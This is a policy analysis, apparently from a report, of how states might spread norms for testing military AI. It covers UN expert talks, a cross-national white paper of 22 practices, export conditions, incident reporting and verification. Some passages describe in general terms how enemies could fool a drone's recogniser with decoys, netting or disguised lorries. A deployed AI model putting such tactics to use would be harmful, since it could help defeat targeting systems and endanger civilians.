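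The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, says that before deployment and throughout a weapon's life, states "should" ensure that the people responsible for it understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. One way to do this is by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". States should also carry out legal reviews, repeat them after changes that significantly affect how the weapon selects or attacks targets, and take measures against automation bias. The draft gives no failure rate or number of trials and does not require an evaluator independent of the developer.

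Another part of the draft may give states a stronger reason to test. It prohibits a state from using an autonomous weapon if it cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as humanitarian law requires. A government without test data would struggle to explain how it had anticipated those effects. Because this clause is a prohibition and the one on testing is a recommendation, lawyers could achieve more by asking for the evidence behind a state's predictions than by asking whether it had tested, although the state would still be judging its own evidence.

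The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This excludes the patrol drone and, as American officials describe its use, the Maven Smart System. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded two understandings of this definition before the group adopted its report. A weapon counts if it can work this way, whatever its designers intended, so a manufacturer can't exempt it by adding a button that lets an operator choose the targets. A weapon also counts if its users name only a class of target, such as tanks, and leave it to find them. That second understanding doesn't apply if the users have picked out a particular formation themselves.

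### What changed in the final days

Two days before the deadline, delegations were still discussing what kind of simulation to ask for. Mexico's delegate supported the word "realistic", arguing that tests have to reflect how unpredictable combat is, and also accepted the idea of "representative" simulations, which the ICRC had raised (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

The difference between "realistic" and "representative" would matter to a tester, who would want a simulation to be both. A realistic simulation resembles what the weapon's sensors would detect, while a representative one contains the right mix of situations. A simulation with too many military vehicles could look realistic and still lead a commander to expect far fewer wrong marks than crews will see in service.

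The chair made other changes to win consensus, which he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Because nobody can guarantee that a person understands a weapon, he replaced a duty to ensure that people understand it with a duty to ensure that it can be understood. A test report that no commander had read could satisfy the new wording.

The chair also removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Without that paragraph, governments are under less pressure to find out whether they can use a weapon lawfully before they buy it. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

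Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation of the report. It said that the report created no new legal obligations and that the passages containing "must" restated duties each state already had. It also said that the report did not require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An outside evaluator would probably need at least some of these to check a state's tests, so under Turkey's interpretation the report gives no basis for such a check.

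### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, reports that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin.

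The talks ended after 4 a.m. on the Saturday with an agreement that the experts would spend two more years on an instrument. They can also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

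Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, quotes a campaigner who dismissed the outcome as putting the problem off for another two years. Both descriptions are fair, because the group previously had to list elements and now has to produce an instrument, but any state can still block it in 2028.

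The conference created no duty to test military AI and set no standard for testing it. The negotiators can now try to turn the "should" in the testing clause into an obligation, or they could lose the clause altogether.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took that route and obtained treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated that way could include a firm duty to test, but it would probably not bind the states that make most of these weapons.

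### The texts compared

| Text | Who supports it | Who stayed out or objected | Testing before use | Binding? Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | China, Russia and India, which prefer UN bodies | Yes, "appropriate and rigorous", for well-defined uses | Political promise; no checks |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60, including the US and China | Russia, which was not invited | Only a warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Political promise; no checks |
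| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60, including the US | China attended but did not endorse | A commitment to discuss protocols | Political promise; no checks |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | The US and China; strained transatlantic relations put off some others | Yes, in general terms | Political promise; no checks |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 states | Russia and North Korea voted against | No | Recommendation; asks for states' views |
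| Experts' text on autonomous weapons, 2026 | All 128 parties to the convention | Turkey joined but rejects any new duties; Russia sees no need for new restrictions | Yes, as a "should" in the December 2025 draft | Not binding; each state judges itself |
| Review conference decision, November 2026 | The parties, by consensus | The US, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules | Left to the next two years of talks | Legal form undecided; no checks |

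### The 22 practices

The most detailed agreement on testing comes from experts who were not speaking for governments. In December 2024, a group from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a white paper with 22 model practices for testing military AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they discussed and revised it for nearly two years in a track 2 dialogue between academics. They wanted to find out whether experts from several delegations could agree at all. Participants in earlier meetings had backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, law, business and computer science. Some came from Russia, but CNAS does not list Russians among those who completed the paper.

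*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* contains the full wording. Ten practices concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building. The table covers the main technical points and the decisions the experts left to whoever applies the practices.

| Subject | What the experts agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use, fill gaps with synthetic data, and keep track of where all data came from | How much synthetic data is too much |
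| Timing | Plan tests from the start of design; test before deployment, before each move to a different environment, and until retirement | How different an environment has to be |
| Simulation | State when testers will simulate, in how much detail, and how they will validate the results | How closely simulated and live results must agree |
| Operators | Find out how well people can supervise the system under operational conditions | What share of errors they must catch |
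| Whole systems | Test the parts, the assembled system and its links to older equipment | How to cover every combination in a large network |
| Enemy action | Have red teams attack the system and the assumptions behind it | How much time and money the red team needs |
| Law | Design tests so that reviewers can judge whether the system can comply with humanitarian law | What error rate a reviewer should accept |
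| Service use | Check that the system still meets its goals, and correct it if it does not | When to withdraw it |

Much of this matches the procedure for the patrol drone. For example, the practice on moving a system to a different environment would have required the army to retest the recogniser before using it in the neighbouring district. The experts accept that a retest may be narrower than the original tests, which makes the rule more practical. They also want test plans to state who may update a model in the field and what the unit using it must do.

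The practices are strictest about language models. When these models are part of systems that support critical decisions or control weapons, testers must show that errors stay within "negligible limits", which someone has to specify beforehand. This requirement goes further than the Pentagon's operational testing manual, which leaves out generative AI. Testers may be unable to meet it, because demonstrating a very low error rate takes so many trials.

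The wording on operators is similarly ambitious. Testing is supposed to ensure that weapons and critical decision-support systems are under "complete control" and that human commanders remain responsible for targeting. A trial can measure control but will rarely show that it is complete. The drone's operators let through many wrong marks even at a normal pace, yet an army could still say that people were responsible for every decision.

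The experts warn separately about systems that keep learning while deployed. These systems may improve, but they may also change into a state nobody has tested, and an attacker can try to influence what they learn. The experts want special care, particularly for lethal weapons, but do not rule such systems out. The governments' draft of December 2025 is stricter on one point. Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning in real time.

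For strategic command and control, the experts want testers to identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, along with ways to prevent, detect and correct them. They also want governments to draw on civilian standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE, to publish parts of their testing processes and to consider common rules for investigating serious incidents. Until states have more experience, the experts want them to follow the precautionary principle, which means approaching a new technology with "caution, pause, and review" while its effects are unknown or in dispute.

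### What agreement between experts shows

The white paper shows that experts from rival countries can agree on how to describe good testing. They could have disagreed about whether AI needs continual testing or whether operators belong in the test. The paper also gives diplomats a text to start from. Chinese scholars who take part in such talks would probably avoid endorsing anything their government strongly opposed, so their agreement is weak evidence that Beijing finds the wording tolerable.

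The experts' agreement is not evidence that any government follows the practices. The experts had no power to order trials, and they left out the numbers that armed forces would be most likely to disagree about. Two states could therefore both claim to test "as close as possible" to real conditions, even if one tested at 30 sites and the other at three. People who attend these dialogues for two years also tend to believe in them, and may be more cautious than the officials who buy weapons.

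American policy has since moved away from the paper's advice. The government wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and its defence secretary considers delay the greater risk, which conflicts with the precautionary principle. The experts seem to have expected a gap between their paper and official policy, since one of their practices is that governments should consider which of the others could become politically or legally binding, and how to enforce them.

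### Other channels between rivals

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its work has included a glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions matter because two governments that mean different things by "validation" could sign the same statement on testing and then do different things. Chinese and European experts published the results of their own dialogue in April 2026. Such dialogues can help governments prepare for talks, but they do not commit them to test anything.

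Official discussions have dealt more with the use of military AI and its accidents than with testing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and its leaders could still receive a false alarm from poorly tested warning software.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. If it covers military systems, a government whose autonomous boat fired on a foreign patrol could use it to explain quickly that the shot was a fault. The other government would have more reason to believe this if it already knew something about how the boats were tested. But an incident channel is used after a failure, and nothing announced so far commits either country to test military systems or discuss how it tests them.

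### Testing rules and prohibitions

Supporters of a testing norm generally assume that states will build autonomous weapons and want them to work as intended. The American commission on AI took this view in 2021, when it argued against a global ban. Russia goes further and opposes any new restrictions. Its delegate said in September 2026 that existing law was sufficient, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with humanitarian law.

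Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The ICRC similarly calls for binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and limit how states develop and use the others. Under such rules, a state could keep a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, subject to restrictions, but would have to give up a drone that targets people on its own, even if tests showed that it never mistook a civilian for a fighter.

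Campaigners worry that testing rules could make such a drone acceptable. A government could publish its test results, point out that it had followed the agreed practice, and argue that a ban was unnecessary. This worry has some basis, since Russia and Turkey both joined the consensus on the experts' text, which includes a passage on testing, while opposing new legal restrictions. Delay adds to the problem, because states will find it harder to give up weapons they have already bought, tested and built into their plans.

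Stop Killer Robots also doubts that the tests would work. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, it argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex ones could not be tested reliably in this way. This claim is too strong for image recognisers, because testers can estimate their failure rates if they check the simulation against live trials. It is much more convincing for AI agents that choose their own sources of information and whose behaviour changes with what they remember, and for any failure too rare to appear in a trial.

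Supporters of testing can reply that a ban on unpredictable weapons depends on testing to identify them. Without agreed tests, each government would declare its own weapons predictable. Testing can also give lawyers and legislators a reason to stop a weapon, for example if its recogniser marks ambulances as military vehicles in a trial.

This reply doesn't address the moral objection that a machine should never select a human being as a target. Someone who holds that view has no reason to change it because the machine becomes more accurate. A testing rule could at least avoid prejudging the question by stating that a weapon that passes its tests may still be unlawful or prohibited. Legal weapons reviews already follow this principle.

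The two camps were closer in Geneva than this argument suggests. Mexico, one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, also pressed for tests that reflect real combat. The ICRC helped with the wording on simulations. Stop Killer Robots asked the group to keep the paragraph that contains the testing clause and to make its requirements legally binding. Human Rights Watch, which also wants new law, told the group in September that a structure combining prohibitions with regulations was a "valuable framework" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). These groups oppose testing only when it replaces a ban.

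The disagreement also concerns only some military AI. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the patrol drone or other software that recommends targets to a person, although an error in such software can kill just as many civilians. States in Geneva are not negotiating any rules for these systems, so testing norms for them would not compete with a prohibition.

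## Ways to spread testing norms between allies and rivals

Nobody is negotiating rules for software like the patrol drone's, so a testing norm would have to spread through what states publish, buy, teach and ask of one another. Anyone planning this has to choose a partner and a subject, and decide how each side would tell whether the other was complying. The tools below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

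| Tool | With whom | What changes hands | How compliance would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing procedures | Everyone | A description of how the state tests | Budgets, staff and test ranges that fit the description |
| Common standards and shared ranges | Allies | Methods, range time and some results | Allies attend the trials |
| Conditions on sales | Buyers and suppliers | Test evidence for one product | The buyer repeats some of the tests |
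| Training | Any state | Methods | The quality of the trainees' own test plans |
| Incident reports | Allies first, then rivals | Facts about failures | Reports that match what the other side saw |
| Rules on behaviour | Rivals | Promises about what machines will do | What the machines do at sea or in the air |

### Publishing one's own procedures

A state can start on its own by describing how it tests. Horowitz and Scharre, in their CNAS report, suggest that defence leaders publicly stress the need for strong testing, and that governments publish details of their test processes without revealing what their systems can do. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of weapons, urging other countries to carry out strict reviews without sharing its own reviews of particular weapons. Public commitments also help inside a government, because officials who want more testing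 can point to them.

The experts' white paper, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, asks states to consider publishing several kinds of information, none of which are test results: their documentation standards, their design policy and doctrine, their procedures for legal review, and the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test safety-critical parts and how severe an accident would be.

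A government can publish all this and still not test. CNAS warns that statements that contradict a state's conduct are unconvincing and can damage the norm, and that statements are more powerful when the state also invests heavily in testing. American appeals for rigorous testing have probably become less persuasive since the Pentagon halved the staff of its operational testing office.

An example with invented figures shows how much publishing test procedures should change a rival's mind. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an army tests its drones properly. It expects 80 per cent of armies that test to publish their procedures, and 30 per cent of those that don't test to publish procedures anyway to look as if they do. When the army publishes, the rival's estimate should rise to 73 per cent, which is above the two-thirds confidence a state needed in the assurance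 game for testing to be its better choice. If armies that skip tests published just as often as the others, the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. A state that wants rivals to believe it should therefore publish evidence that is expensive to fake, such as its spending on test ranges and the number of testers it employs.

### What the drone's army could disclose

The army that flies the patrol drone could publish a notice like this one.

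The army tests recognition software in stages: the training data, the model alone, the model inside the aircraft, simulated flights, live flights, and trials with ordinary operators. It classes any failure that could kill someone as catastrophic. It tests again after retraining, after a change of camera, computer or radio link, before use in a new region or season, and when an enemy finds a new way to deceive the software. It repeats some live trials at least once a year. After seeing the test results, a lawyer from outside the programme reviews each new use.

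The notice leaves out anything that would help an enemy defeat the drone.

| Withheld | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|
| Scores in each condition | Move vehicles when the recogniser misses most, such as under nets in low sun |
| Known failures | Copy the way of parking and netting that hides most vehicles |
| Exact operating limits | Travel when visibility is below 5 km, or switch to pickup trucks |
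| The number of false marks that switches the boxes off | Disguise enough farm lorries to make the army switch them off itself |

If an enemy knows the exact threshold for the retest trigger in the last row, they can try to force a retest. The army should therefore publish the kinds of event that lead to a retest but keep the thresholds secret.

A rival could conclude from the notice that the army knows a move to a new region requires new tests, and could hold the army to that standard. If the drones appeared over territory captured only days earlier, the rival could reasonably suspect that the army had not run live trials there.

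The rival could not conclude from the notice that the army followed its procedure at home, or that the drone passed. It also would not learn how strict the passing standard was, since the notice would read the same whether the army allowed the drone to wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles or 1 in 20. Civilians in the district would not learn how often the drone's marks lead to a strike on one of them.

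### Standards and test ranges among allies

Allies can show each other much more than rivals can, and they have a practical reason to, since they may have to fight alongside one another's software. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a report for CSET, found that the United States already had many of the legal arrangements it would need. As of 2021 it had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with Australia, Canada and nine European countries. It also had a separate programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and talks had begun on another with Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

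Under these agreements, one country can use another's test range and pay for each use, which avoids a long negotiation over the budget for a joint range. It can also post its own staff there and exchange test data legally. A single arrangement can cover several test periods over a number of years, which suits software that needs regular retesting.

Testing on a foreign range can also strengthen the evidence. In the earlier example, 300 vehicles filmed at 30 sites counted as only about 81 independent trials, because results at the same site tend to agree. Filming another 300 vehicles at those sites would raise the figure to about 90. Filming 300 at 30 new sites in an ally's farmland would instead raise it to about 162, if the farmland was within the drone's operating limits. Stanley-Lockman adds that predictable performance on an unfamiliar range has a political benefit, because it shows allies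 that the system was not just fitted to American tests.

Common standards would let allies use each other's results instead of repeating every test. Two armies could agree that one vehicle counts as one trial, that no site appears in both the training and the test images, and that every report gives the number of vehicles, sites and errors. They would not need the same passing score, because each army could use the error rates to work out what share of the system's marks would be wrong in its own traffic.

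In the Indo-Pacific, the American network reached only Australia and New Zealand, so Japan, South Korea and India would have needed new agreements or some other mechanism. Governments may also hesitate to share data that expose their systems' weaknesses, and often the supplier owns the data. Stanley-Lockman expected that skilled testers would be hard to find and that European Union countries might prefer to invest in their own facilities if joint testing became expensive. Allies can begin with an uncontroversial subject, as the United States and Singapore did in 2019 when they chose disaster relief for a joint military AI project.

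### Conditions on exports and purchases

Sellers of military AI can refuse to supply a system to armed forces that will not test it, and buyers can require evidence that it has been tested. These conditions could spread testing norms to armed forces that buy military AI because they cannot develop it, and which may have few testers of their own.

Suppose the army sells the patrol drone to a country with forests and snow, both outside the drone's operating limits. The contract could require live trials at the buyer's sites before the drone enters service. It could also give the buyer's testers direct access to the model and require the seller to tell the buyer about failures that other users find. Finally, it could hold back each update until the buyer has run the new version on a fixed, secret set of its own video.

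The American Foreign Comparative Testing programme is a precedent for encouraging testing through procurement. It has a small annual budget to test products from allies and partners, and Stanley-Lockman reports that 280 of its projects over 40 years led to purchases. Foreign suppliers had a reason to welcome the tests because passing could win them an American contract. Most of those purchases predate the wide military use of machine learning, so they provide little evidence of how well such a programme would judge a recognition system.

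The main weakness of export conditions is that a government in a hurry can buy from a supplier that doesn't require testing. The first seller then loses both the sale and its influence over how the buyer tests. Conditions work better if the main suppliers adopt them together, or if the seller pays for the trials so that they look like part of the service. A buyer might also run a token trial to satisfy the contract. The seller can discourage this by asking for the full results before releasing the next update, though some buyers will not want a foreign company to know where their drones fail.

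### Training for other states

A government can't meet a condition on testing, or write a useful incident report, unless somebody in its armed forces knows how to test. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* suggests training programmes that bring together technical, military, political and legal experts. This mix makes sense because good testers can achieve little if the minister has already announced the fielding date, or if the lawyer never asks how often the system wrongly marks ambulances as targets.

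A course can use an invented system, so nobody has to reveal a real one. Trainees might receive a set of images with planted faults, such as a lorry that appears in both the training and the test images, wrong labels, and tanks shown only on gravel. The instructors would count how many faults the trainees found before scoring the model. That count is a better measure of the course than attendance figures, and a test plan that the trainees write back home a year later is a better measure than either.

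A course for officers from a rival state would need a narrower syllabus. It could cover how to plan a trial and judge the results, but leave out the red team's methods for deceiving recognisers.

### Exchanging incident reports

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* proposes standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI, in both exercises and operations. Governments would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to qualify and whether an investigation should extend beyond the country concerned. They would also have to decide how investigators get access to secret information, what the state does to correct the fault, and how much it tells others.

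Suppose artillery destroys an ambulance that the drone had marked as military. The army responsible could report that mud covered the ambulance's markings, that the operator confirmed the drone's marking in four seconds, and that headquarters had no second source. It could leave out the software version and the image features that caused the model's error. Other armies could then add muddy ambulances to their own tests. The British inquiry into the Tornado shows that such a report is possible. Its published summary listed eight contributory factors, including an identification code that nobody had loaded, and other forces could check for the same faults.

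Incident reports may also suit rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that if the United States helps make Chinese AI safer, it must avoid advancing China's capabilities, and that incident reporting and risk management protocols are therefore a safer choice than technical cooperation.

States that report honestly can look worse than states that hide their accidents. Reports should therefore give the number of flights as well as accidents. States could exchange these reports privately at first to reduce embarrassment.

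A government could abuse the exchange by attacking on purpose and then reporting a software fault. The other side would have to judge whether the reported fault fits what its own forces saw. It could also watch what the government does next, since a navy that has really lost control of an armed boat has good reason to bring the others of that type back to port.

### Rules for how machines behave

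Rivals can check a promise about behaviour more easily than a promise about testing. Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet foreign forces. Other states could see whether an autonomous boat kept its distance, even though they could not read its code. The agreement might also include notice before a state sends such machines into a disputed area, and a hotline for questions about them.

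Such an agreement would promote testing indirectly, because a navy can't promise that its boats will keep their distance unless it knows that they do. Suppose the rule is 500 metres, and a navy says its tests show that its boats come closer in at most 1 encounter in 100. Over the next year, a rival records 6 breaches in 100 encounters. If the navy's figure were right and the encounters were independent, 6 or more breaches would occur in only about 1 such year in 2,000. Either the tests missed something or somebody ordered the boats to go closer, and the rival has grounds to complain in both cases. The rival's observations would not show how the boats behave in war, when they may run with different settings.

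A state can also announce a rule on its own, for example that its autonomous ships will fire back if attacked. If every state did this and no machine fired first, the result could be stable. But a ship that mistook a signal flare for gunfire would fire first, so the state would have to test how reliably its ships recognise an attack.

CNAS has two related proposals with more obvious problems. States could mark their machines with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, but a state could lie, and foreign crews could misread an honest mark. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Compliance would be easy to check, because other states could see whether a boat was in the area. But ownership of the most dangerous areas is often disputed, and a government may fear that keeping its machines out would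 weaken its claim.

There has been at least some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement as an example.

### Incidents at Sea, 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft passed dangerously close. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the two countries signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, banned simulated attacks, and called for three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. It did not limit the size of either fleet. Naval attachés passed on reports of incidents, and the two sides met every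 year to review them.

The agreement seems to have reduced the danger without ending it. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. A history by David Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*. The model also spread, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement.

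Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons why the two governments wanted an agreement: both feared that an incident could escalate, their surveillance of each other had become more similar, and relations were improving. Privacy helped to sustain the agreement once it was in force. The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, quotes a diplomat who attended two of the annual reviews in the 1980s. At one, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

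The reviews continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated violations around one of its ships in the Barents Sea, and the navy's chief considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and it went ahead (Winkler, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, 2022). Complaints also led to changes. Lehman said patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The two navies were still meeting nearly half a century after the signing (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

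Similar arrangements between the United States and China, made in 1998 and 2014, have worked less well. Redden and Saunders attributed this to China's conduct rather than to the rules. China regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile, and harassed the ships and aircraft to discourage it. Rules for avoiding accidents can do little about danger that one side creates on purpose. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that each side now tends to learn of its own forces' alleged misconduct through social media, which makes a private admission much less likely.

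An agreement on testing would lack some of the conditions that helped in 1972. A foreign navy can't see a skipped test the way two crews can both see a near-collision. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish one pilot, but a software fault may affect every boat in a fleet, and the other side can't watch the repair and retest. The two sides' interests may also be less equal, since if only one navy has many autonomous boats, it gives up more by restricting them.

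The annual review would transfer well. A navy could explain in private why its boat came too close and what it had retested, and the other navy could see over the following year whether the boats behaved differently.

### Nuclear weapon locks

American help with nuclear weapon locks is a closer parallel to testing because it concerned how a rival built its own weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union, hoping it would adopt them too. RAND writes that the United States may again want to keep its competitors "safer to assure its own safety".

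In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists worked closely on warhead safety, but the United States declined to help China with locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple idea in a speech or a conversation. Sharing complex technology takes long contact between experts who trust each other, because much of their knowledge is unwritten. The helper also risks revealing details of its own weapons.

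A state can publish some of what it knows about testing, such as the simple idea of retesting a system before moving it to a new region. Other skills take practice, such as building a test set that shares nothing with the training data, or finding out why a simulator's results differ from those of live flights. If rivals may want to share such skills one day, their experts need to meet before then. Official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security has broken down, but NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, reports that experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026. Similar meetings between military AI testers would cost little.

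The comparison with locks is limited because better testing of a recogniser tends to make it more effective as well as safer. A lock makes unauthorised use of a warhead less likely but does not make the warhead more accurate. Developers may also retrain a recogniser every few months, while a lock's function stays the same.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot confirm from a published procedure that a state ran the tests described in it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No similar measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would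 accept.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They find that many of the ideal technical methods do not work yet, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Although they were writing about AI development, access could help with weapons trials too. The drone's army could invite foreign observers to place 59 military vehicles at different sites of their choice. If the drone found them all, the observers could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 in 20 in those conditions.

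Visitors would also learn how well the drone works, so an army would allow such a visit by an ally long before it allowed one by a rival. They could not check the more important limit, on false marks, in a short visit, because that requires testing the drone on 2,995 civilian vehicles without an error. It is therefore more realistic for rivals to negotiate over things they can observe from outside, such as how a boat behaves or whether a state reports its accidents, and to treat claims about test results as unproven. CNAS concedes that common testing standards would be neither enforceable nor verifiable, but thinks they could still give like-minded states something to rally around.

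### Software that changes after an inspection

Even a perfect inspection covers only the software version the inspectors saw. An army could load different software onto an inspected drone the next day, and the drone would look the same.

A digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, helps with this. Any change to the file produces a different code, so inspectors could record the fingerprint of the tested version without seeing the software itself, and later compare it with the fingerprints of the software on drones in service. If 25 of the army's 500 drones ran an untested version, inspectors who checked 56 drones at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25. They would need equipment that both sides trust, and the army would have to let foreigners touch its drones. Few rivals would agree to that today, but allies could do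 it, and so could a seller that wants to know whether a buyer is using approved software.

A fingerprint of the software would not reveal a change in an AI agent's memory, so states could agree that test evidence for agents expires after a fixed period and that each will notify the other of major updates. These notices would not prove that a state had retested its system, but if it announced ten updates and no new trials, its partner could ask why.

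### Careful states that bind only themselves

A state that keeps its promises may wait for its tests while a less scrupulous rival goes ahead. The risk depends on what the state has promised. Checking that a crew can switch the drone's boxes off takes little time and protects the army whatever its rival does, so the army loses almost nothing by promising to do it. A promise to wait a year before fielding any new recogniser would be much riskier. States can make the first kind of promise unilaterally and keep the second for agreements in which the other side gives something visible in return. They can also limit an agreement to a few years or let members suspend it in war after giving notice. Horowitz and Scharre make a similar point about nuclear weapons: a government that wants firm human control over its own launches can limit the use of AI in them without first verifying what its rivals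 do.

### Methods that improve a rival's weapons

Helping a rival test its military AI may improve its weapons, even if the help is limited to systems whose failures could harm other states. A state can reduce this risk by choosing which testing methods to share.

| Method | Effect on the rival's accidents | Effect on its fighting power | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a warning system's false alarms over a full year | Fewer | Small | Rivals |
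| Testing what an armed boat does when it loses its radio link | Fewer | Small | Rivals |
| Finding gaps in a set of images of military vehicles | Fewer | Better targeting | Allies |
| Deceiving a recogniser with decoys and painted patterns | Fewer, if the rival fixes the faults | Better targeting, and a way to attack other states' systems | Close allies, if anyone |

Sharing even the methods marked for rivals carries some risk. If a navy knows that its armed boats stop safely when they lose contact, it may send them out more often and closer to foreign ships.
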